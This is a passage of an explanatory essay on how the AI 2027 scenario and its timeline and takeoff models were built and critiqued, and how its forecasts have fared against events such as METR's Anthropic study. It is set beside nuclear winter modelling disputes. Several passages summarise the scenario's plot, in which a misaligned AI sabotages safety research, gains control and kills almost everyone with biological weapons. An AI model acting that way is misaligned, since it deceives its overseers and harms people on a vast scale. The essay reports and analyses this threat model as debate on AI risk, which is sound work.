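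To narrow the range, the National Academies called for a series of comparisons in which several groups run their models with identical inputs, so that any differences in the results must come from the models. One set would compare models of fires, another of smoke rise, and another of climate, with each set passing a range of values to the next. Climate scientists have long used this approach to study global warming. The Los Alamos team's run with Mills's soot was a small example, and it located the disagreement more precisely than years of separate studies had.

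### Do the findings follow the employer?

Ross, a historian writing for the Arms Control Association, explains the dispute by where the scientists work. He observes that those at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally played them down. The weapons laboratories depend on spending on nuclear arms, and part of the case for that spending would weaken if even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Ross also complains that the weapons scientists do not work with their civilian colleagues and present themselves as the neutral party. He accepts that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian studies is often legitimate.

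The broad pattern holds, with important exceptions. Malone's group at Los Alamos strengthened the case for nuclear winter in 1986 by showing that sunlight could keep soot where rain would not remove it. MacCracken, at Livermore, calculated severe cooling in 1983. The best-known revision toward milder effects came from Thompson and Schneider at NCAR, a civilian research centre. More recently, the Livermore team found significant cooling with high fuel loads, and even the Los Alamos team confirmed the effect of 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere.

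Ross also slightly overstates the lack of cooperation. The Los Alamos team used NCAR's climate model, and Reisner gave a seminar there in November 2019 where he asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties. The source of funding is also a poor guide to the 2025 review's conclusions. The National Academies carried out the review under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, but the committee endorsed neither side.

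Shared authors and inputs may explain the dispute as much as employers do. Toon or Robock, and often both, helped write most of the studies that found severe effects, and these studies mostly rely on the 2007 fuel estimates. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* shows that other teams have also simulated 5 Tg of soot. But like the matching results of 1983, these simulations assume an amount of soot, so they cannot test whether a war would produce that much.

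An employer's interests could influence which worst case a scientist chooses to study, so readers have reason to look closely at each paper's assumptions about fuel, the dryness of the air and the choice of target. But readers can't work out from those interests how many kilograms of fuel there are in a street in Lahore.

### The position in late 2026

All the groups accept that several teragrams of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet for years, and that rain would quickly remove smoke that stayed low. They also agree that how high smoke rises depends on the strength of the fire and on atmospheric conditions. They disagree about how much fuel modern cities contain, whether concrete districts can support firestorms, how much of the fuel would become soot, and how much of that soot would rise too high for rain to remove. The number of cities that would burn in a real war depends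 on military and political decisions, which fire models cannot predict.

Some of the missing evidence would not be hard to collect. Toon was due to lecture on these gaps at Stanford University in October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings around the world, which would improve estimates of fuel. It also says that measurements of smoke from burning buildings are "now non-existent" and that no federal agency has set up a research programme since the National Academies called for one.

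The next large assessment will come from an independent United Nations scientific panel, which the General Assembly voted for in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. The panel's study of the physical and social effects of nuclear war is due in 2027. According to Ross, it will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. The panel was still working in November 2026, when Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a workshop in Stockholm. Without new measurements of fuel and smoke in cities, the panel will have to rely on the same disputed estimates.

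## How AI 2027 and similar scenarios were built

The TTAPS group ran its climate model before Sagan wrote the magazine article. *AI 2027* largely reversed this order. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote a first draft of the story in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the team built its models of timing later. Lifland describes the process in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research.

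### A story with models attached

Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's future, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new scenario as the sequel he had promised. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024 and worked on every part of the story. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander spent the least time on the project, but Lifland thinks his rewriting probably contributed a lot to its success.

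Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. War games can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, but they provide little evidence of how likely a scenario is, because the organisers choose the starting point.

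The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's judgement. When the writing began, 2027 was roughly his median for AGI. His median had moved later by the time the team published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the date stayed. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland says the team used the timing models mainly to explain its reasoning, though they also affected the spacing of events. The forecasts of computing power were made earlier and used more or less directly in the story.

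In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI of which the company could run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. In the AI 2027 scenario, this happens in March 2027. After allowing for politics and the economy, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch put it at 2033.

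### From coding to superintelligence

After the superhuman coder, the story moves very fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, calculated the later dates by guessing how long each advance would take human researchers working without AI, and then dividing by how much AI would speed them up:

calendar time = years of human work ÷ speed-up from AI

| Step | Date in the story | Basis |
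|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | March 2027 | Measured trend in AI abilities, extended with estimates |
| AI matches the best human researchers, but works faster | August 2027 | Probably about 4 years of human work; speed-up rises from 5 to 25 |
| AI is far better than any human researcher | November 2027 | 19 years of human work; speed-up rises from 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 95 years of human work; speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 |
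| AI has its own goals | During 2027 | A list of hypotheses, from which the team picked one |
| People vote to race or slow down | Late 2027 | War games and judgement |
| AI kills almost everyone ("race" ending) | 2030 | Judgement |

In the third row, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The speed-up grows during this step, which took about four months in the simulation. If the speed-ups were a fifth as large throughout, the step would take about 20 months.

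The first four rows use numbers, but only the first starts from a measured trend. For the speed-up of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster. They guessed that research as a whole would become only 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They based the figure of 25 mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. For the last step, their 80 percent range for how long the work would take humans ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there was too little evidence to avoid it.

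TTAPS also multiplied uncertain quantities, but a survey of buildings or a test fire could reduce the uncertainty in most of them. No comparable measurement exists for how long humans would need to build a superintelligence by themselves.

In the scenario's remaining steps, Chinese spies steal the leading company's AI early in 2027, leaving China only a few months behind. The company's AI is "misaligned", meaning its goals conflict with those of its makers, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging research into this problem. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

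In the "race" ending, the AI builds successors that share its goals. People give it more and more control, robots build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AI uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and has a few months to make it work. The company succeeds, although nobody can be very confident of that at the time.

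Lifland acknowledges that some details are unlikely, such as the AI's particular goals, which the team gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also says the team spent some time on a slowdown ending in which solving the safety problem took more than two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. The hopeful ending therefore requires the problem to be fairly easy. The writers included it partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too sure of disaster.

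### How long until an AI can do a month's work?

The measured trend in the first row comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives software tasks to AI models and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best was about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes

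log₂(167 ÷ 1) ≈ 7.4 doublings

| Time per doubling | Total time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 30 months | About September 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 27 months | About May 2027 |

METR estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but the pace since 2024 is closer to every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 data, put the newer growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It expected the pace to drop back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on one kind of training so quickly. Two readers who accept the same starting point and both extend a straight line can therefore get dates two years apart if they use different growth rates. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, answered the charge that the organisation relies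 too much on extending lines by calling a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

This calculation leaves out how reliable the AI has to be. A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to an employer, and Lifland and Jurkovic note that requiring 80 percent success cuts the time horizon to about a fifth. Making up the difference takes another 2.3 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at the rates in the table.

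The extrapolation also assumes that a time horizon of one month on METR's tests is enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic thought it would take six working weeks, while Lifland said ten working years. Getting from one month to ten years takes almost seven more doublings, which adds four years at the slowest pace and two at the fastest.

The tests are also tidier than real jobs. A program can score most of the tasks automatically, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so in 2025 a month-long task was far longer than any METR had measured. The calculation also doesn't estimate how long superintelligence would take after that.

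### A curve that reaches infinity

Besides a straight line, Lifland and Jurkovic considered a trend in which each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic 40 percent. Their main reason was that a two-month task does not seem much harder for a person than a one-month task, whereas a two-day task is a bigger step up from a one-day task.

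In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. Its main target was this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.65, and so on. However many doublings there are, they never add up to more than

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Because each doubling is shorter than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028, whether the AI starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. With Lifland's inputs, an AI's time horizon grows from 15 minutes to ten working years by about April 2031 if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and by about April 2028 if the doublings shrink, even before the model adds any help from AI in doing research. The choice of curve changes the date by three years, and the data don't show which curve is right. The critic fitted two different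 accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found almost no difference in fit, although by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

The critique found other problems. Even the "exponential" version of the model accelerated, because it assumed AI would speed up research. The team's preferred method starts from the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters chose by judgement. A graph that the team published and shared online as its prediction had not come from the model.

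Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical output and apologised for it. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and gave the critic a $500 reward. But they maintained that the forecast had value, arguing that many important influences on AI progress have no good data, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out, and leaving them out is also a guess. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model.

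That is a fair defence of making the estimates, but not of how the team presented them. A reader who saw simulations and a fitted curve could easily think the data had produced the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a warning about intuition to their forecast too, and corrected a mistake in the code. In an example they give, AI should have been speeding up progress by 1.87 times at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the mistake made it 3.06 times. The error shifted the preferred model's median by about nine months.

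That method lists the "gaps" between passing a test and doing the real job, then adds up the time needed to close each one. *Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general doubt about it, because people have often found new gaps after closing the ones they knew about. Someone replying there accepts the warning but argues that earlier tests were more obviously far from real work.

### Would a faster coder make research faster?

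Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* accepts that very good AI coders are coming soon but disputes how much they would speed up research. AI companies learn mostly by running experiments, which need a lot of computing power. In the story, the company runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027 and has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s (a powerful AI chip) for experiments, or only 25 per copy. The reviewer thinks a sensible company would run about 33,000 copies and use the chips it saved for more experiments. He expects superhuman coders to make research between 20 percent and 3 times faster, not 5 times.

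He also questions the scenario's revenue assumption. To justify so much research, the leading company would have to be earning revenue at a rate of about $120 billion a year by mid-2027, but OpenAI itself did not expect to reach that level until 2029. Lower revenue would mean fewer chips and therefore slower progress.

The point about experiments was a strong one, and the team's next model included them as a separate limit.

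### Do the defences stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the scenario's ending rather than its dates. He argued that it gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Because the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he thought people in 2030 should also have far better protection against disease.

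He roughly estimated that better ventilation and air filters might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would make transmission 18 times lower, which he thought would stop even measles from spreading. He did not claim that people would win such a war, but an AI that was already powerful might decide not to attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

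Buterin said his argument needs three conditions. The leading AI must not control everyone's local security, must not be able to hack all the defences at once, and must not be able to persuade people that they don't need defences. The "race" ending breaks the first condition well before the attack. By 2030 the AIs run almost everything, and the American and Chinese systems work together, so the machines building the defences would be on the attacker's side. In the AXRP interview, Lifland similarly says he thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, the outcome no longer depends on any one method, and that the biological weapon was the example the team chose.

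Buterin's objection is therefore strongest against the earlier part of the story, in which one company pulls so far ahead that nobody else's AI matters. He drew the same lesson, and argued that helping one "good" company win the race could make everyone less safe. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, opened Buterin's essay to discussion the next day. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative version of the story, Kokotajlo agreed that there would be more defensive technology if AI took longer to arrive, and challenged Buterin to write his own scenario.

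### The models that came after

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the two earlier models. It covers three stages, in which AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. Some of the inputs come from data, and the team calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

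The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. In the comparison that gave five years, about two came from assuming that early AI speeds up research less. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and it also contained the coding mistake. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year. Counting the computing power needed for experiments added another, as did various changes to other inputs. The team says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Better modelling similarly changed nuclear winter projections in the 1980s, when researchers added oceans, seasons and infrared radiation.

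Runaway acceleration is also less certain in the new model. In the 2025 version, each doubling in the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new version's middle case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if better research taste alone drives progress. Doublings still get shorter in 38 percent of simulations.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised the model again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had become unhappy relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what task length would indicate fully automated coding. They added two measures, company revenue and "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

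Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method starts at an uplift of 2 and requires an uplift of 20. The extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and uplift reaches 20 in May 2028. But estimates of the starting point differ a lot. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low, while Anthropic employees reported about 4 in a survey. The date moves to about May 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.2, or to about September 2027 if it is 4.

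All three measures gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views. After their own adjustments, their medians for automated coding ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead in between.

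The August revision also made the forecasts conditional, like claims about nuclear winter. They now describe what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so they will be harder to check if governments do restrict AI.

### A plan instead of a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which looks like *AI 2027* but has a different purpose. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement, and each checks that the other is complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

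According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even in this slower future the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work. A Lawfare podcast with Kokotajlo describes the approach as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. This can expose a missing step. For example, one reader complained that the plan leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The method cannot show that two rival governments would agree to the plan.

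Other groups have used many of the same methods. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, also tells dated stories about AI, each with two endings. CFG asked outside experts for comments too, and consulted the *AI 2027* team while preparing the stories. But it wrote five scenarios instead of developing one best guess, and arranged them by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. In one, "The Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent.

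## How the AI scenarios have scored against events

*AI 2027* gives dates for most of its steps, so readers can compare it with events as they happen. They have been able to do the same with Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, since 2021.

In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 forecast, then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. An outside reader was stricter in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), marking 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 as completely correct, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Only 7 of the 35 were completely wrong. That is a good record for such a detailed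 forecast, although the share of completely correct predictions fell from 78 to 44 percent over the three years.

### The authors grade 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their newer scenario with events in its first nine months. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, and the average was about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

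| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score rose much less than predicted. It was 72 percent when the scenario began and gained 2.5 points by mid-year, instead of the predicted 13. By December it had reached 81 percent, still below the 85 percent predicted for mid-year. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. These results are compatible because a company can earn more from AI that customers already find useful, even if its test scores improve slowly.

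Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July that put the pace at about 75 percent, based on newer data. By August, the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was 70 to 90 percent.

### What is weak about grading yourself

Authors who grade their own forecast choose how to weight the predictions and what to compare them with, and here those choices greatly affected the score. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged all 15 numerical predictions directly, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. That lowered their score, which counts in their favour, but another grader could reasonably have averaged the predictions directly.

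They also compared METR's measurements of time horizons with two curves. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published by mistake. A reader who had relied on that graph would count the forecast as a miss.

The weakest measurement is of how much AI speeds up AI research, which the second half of the story depends on. Lifland and Kokotajlo had only another guess to grade their forecast against, and they rated the speedup behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. They had written the scenario before METR's trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wished for "better estimates of uplift".

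Some of the scenario's correct predictions were easy to make. Its account of how companies train a chatbot was already true when it came out, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge. They published a spreadsheet with each numerical prediction and its result, so critics can recalculate the averages.

### What a slower pace does to the dates

A pace can be turned into new dates with a simple rule:

new date = April 2025 + months in the scenario ÷ pace

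The scenario's "takeoff", the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, or roughly months 21 to 32 of the story.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

The last row matches the range Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Even at 65 percent, the scenario would be off by less than two years, a small error for a forecast of this kind.

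But the rule applies a speed measured before the takeoff to the takeoff itself. The length of the takeoff would depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, and a company's 2025 revenue is little help in estimating that.

By autumn 2026 the measurements had also diverged, with revenue ahead of the forecast and time horizons far behind. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The central path from the 2025 model reaches a time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, a twentieth as long, and in October thought this was on track. Public models had matched the same path almost exactly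 in February, but an accelerating curve can look much like a steady one for its first year, so the early match was weak evidence for the acceleration.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025. In April, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. By December, he expected a similar milestone, the "automated coder", in early 2032. The team defines this as AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

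| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time in time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because data on new models fit the faster trend. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, but this was a judgement based on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

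The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In the 16 months after the scenario came out, Lifland's median date for automated coding moved about two years later and then two years earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this team published each change with its reasons, but the shifts show that a single date from them deserves little weight.

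### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest change followed a report about Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, finishing on October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate was based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

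The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Months earlier, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and might just have caught up.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

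Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help its competitors move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself thought open to several interpretations.

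METR has at least been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less certain. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

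### A return to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the *AI 2027* team published a new forecast, saying it was hurrying because the subject was urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They meant an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

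The team reasoned from METR's two main numbers. If progress is 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone makes progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast

In the scenario, AI first speeds up progress this much in about April 2027, so reality was five months ahead on this measure. The result depends heavily on the first number. The calculation gives 1.3 if that number is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, and 2.6 if it is 3, the highest figure that would not have surprised METR.

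The forecasters then extended the trend in several ways. A simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste" gave July or September 2027. An extrapolation based on employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the simulated futures from its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

These results are not independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The February date is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI speed-up this large by November. Such a surprising result suggests that the model, the estimate, or both are wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that match the estimate means trusting both the estimate and the model's forecast of what happens next. The team tried to find out why its model had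 failed but reached no strong conclusions.

Some people who broadly share the team's worries were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warned that some people were overreacting.

### Why faster research might not lead to superintelligence

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then became less comfortable with his own position. His main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is to the step after automated research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields, such as medicine or law, and collecting it could take a long time. METR studied whether AI was speeding up work inside an AI company, so its report contains no evidence about this step.

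He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out the computing power used for training as the main explanation, but not that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would normally give them more chips. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

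Anthropic's staff had reported much larger effects. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated how much the latest model sped up their work, and the figure reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI, and he doubts that the researchers would agree.

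OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, about what they would give up to keep the newest AI. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. This is probably too low for the purpose, because the question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. He estimates that uplift of this size would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, and expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.24 for experimental computing power gives about 1.4, which would explain METR's figure for all developers but not the 1.9 for Anthropic.

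Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that this feedback is too weak to run away, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simplified version of the argument uses a number *r* for how much further progress each unit of progress causes. The total from one initial unit is then

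1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is only 1.11 to 1.25. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. AI can therefore speed up research noticeably without starting an explosion, and a small error in *r* changes the total far more when *r* is near 1 than when it is 0.2.

Naam published in September, before METR's report, and saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate weakens that part of his case, but a single doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. He also conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

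### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

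Google DeepMind had appeared to fall behind its rivals, but its new Gemini models then largely closed the public gap. Tadepalli sees this as evidence against a decisive advantage from AI-assisted research, because if self-improving AI were already deciding the race, a company without a measured speed-up should have found it harder to catch up. But in an interview published on November 29, a week after Tadepalli wrote, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The steady index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it covers an earlier period. METR has not published a comparable study of Google DeepMind, so the difference between the companies may also come from how each one measures progress.

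### How other forecasters did

In October 2026, Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

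The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. He had given that a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, at the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

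Todd's scorecard has some of the same weaknesses as the team's. He chose the forecasts, and he had publicly argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he included his own failures, such as a $225 billion revenue forecast that now looks too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were wrong in both directions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined a survey in which forecasters had overestimated benchmark results and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. *2025 in AI predictions* judged two bolder predictions mostly false. Elon Musk had claimed that AI would probably be smarter than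 any single human by 2025, and another forecaster had given a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Forecasters as a group predicted too much progress on one coding test in 2025 and far too little in mathematics in 2026, so there is no constant bias that readers could correct for. Assuming that vivid AI forecasts must be exaggerated would have misled readers over this period, because the superforecasters' sober forecasts were further off than the scenario's.

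### Pace, takeoff and catastrophe

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The claims in *AI 2027* about the pace of AI's improvement, the takeoff and the catastrophe need to be separated in a similar way.

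The pace of AI progress is the only part of the scenario that has been tested for long. Over about 20 months, AI has improved somewhat more slowly than in the scenario on most measures and faster on a few.

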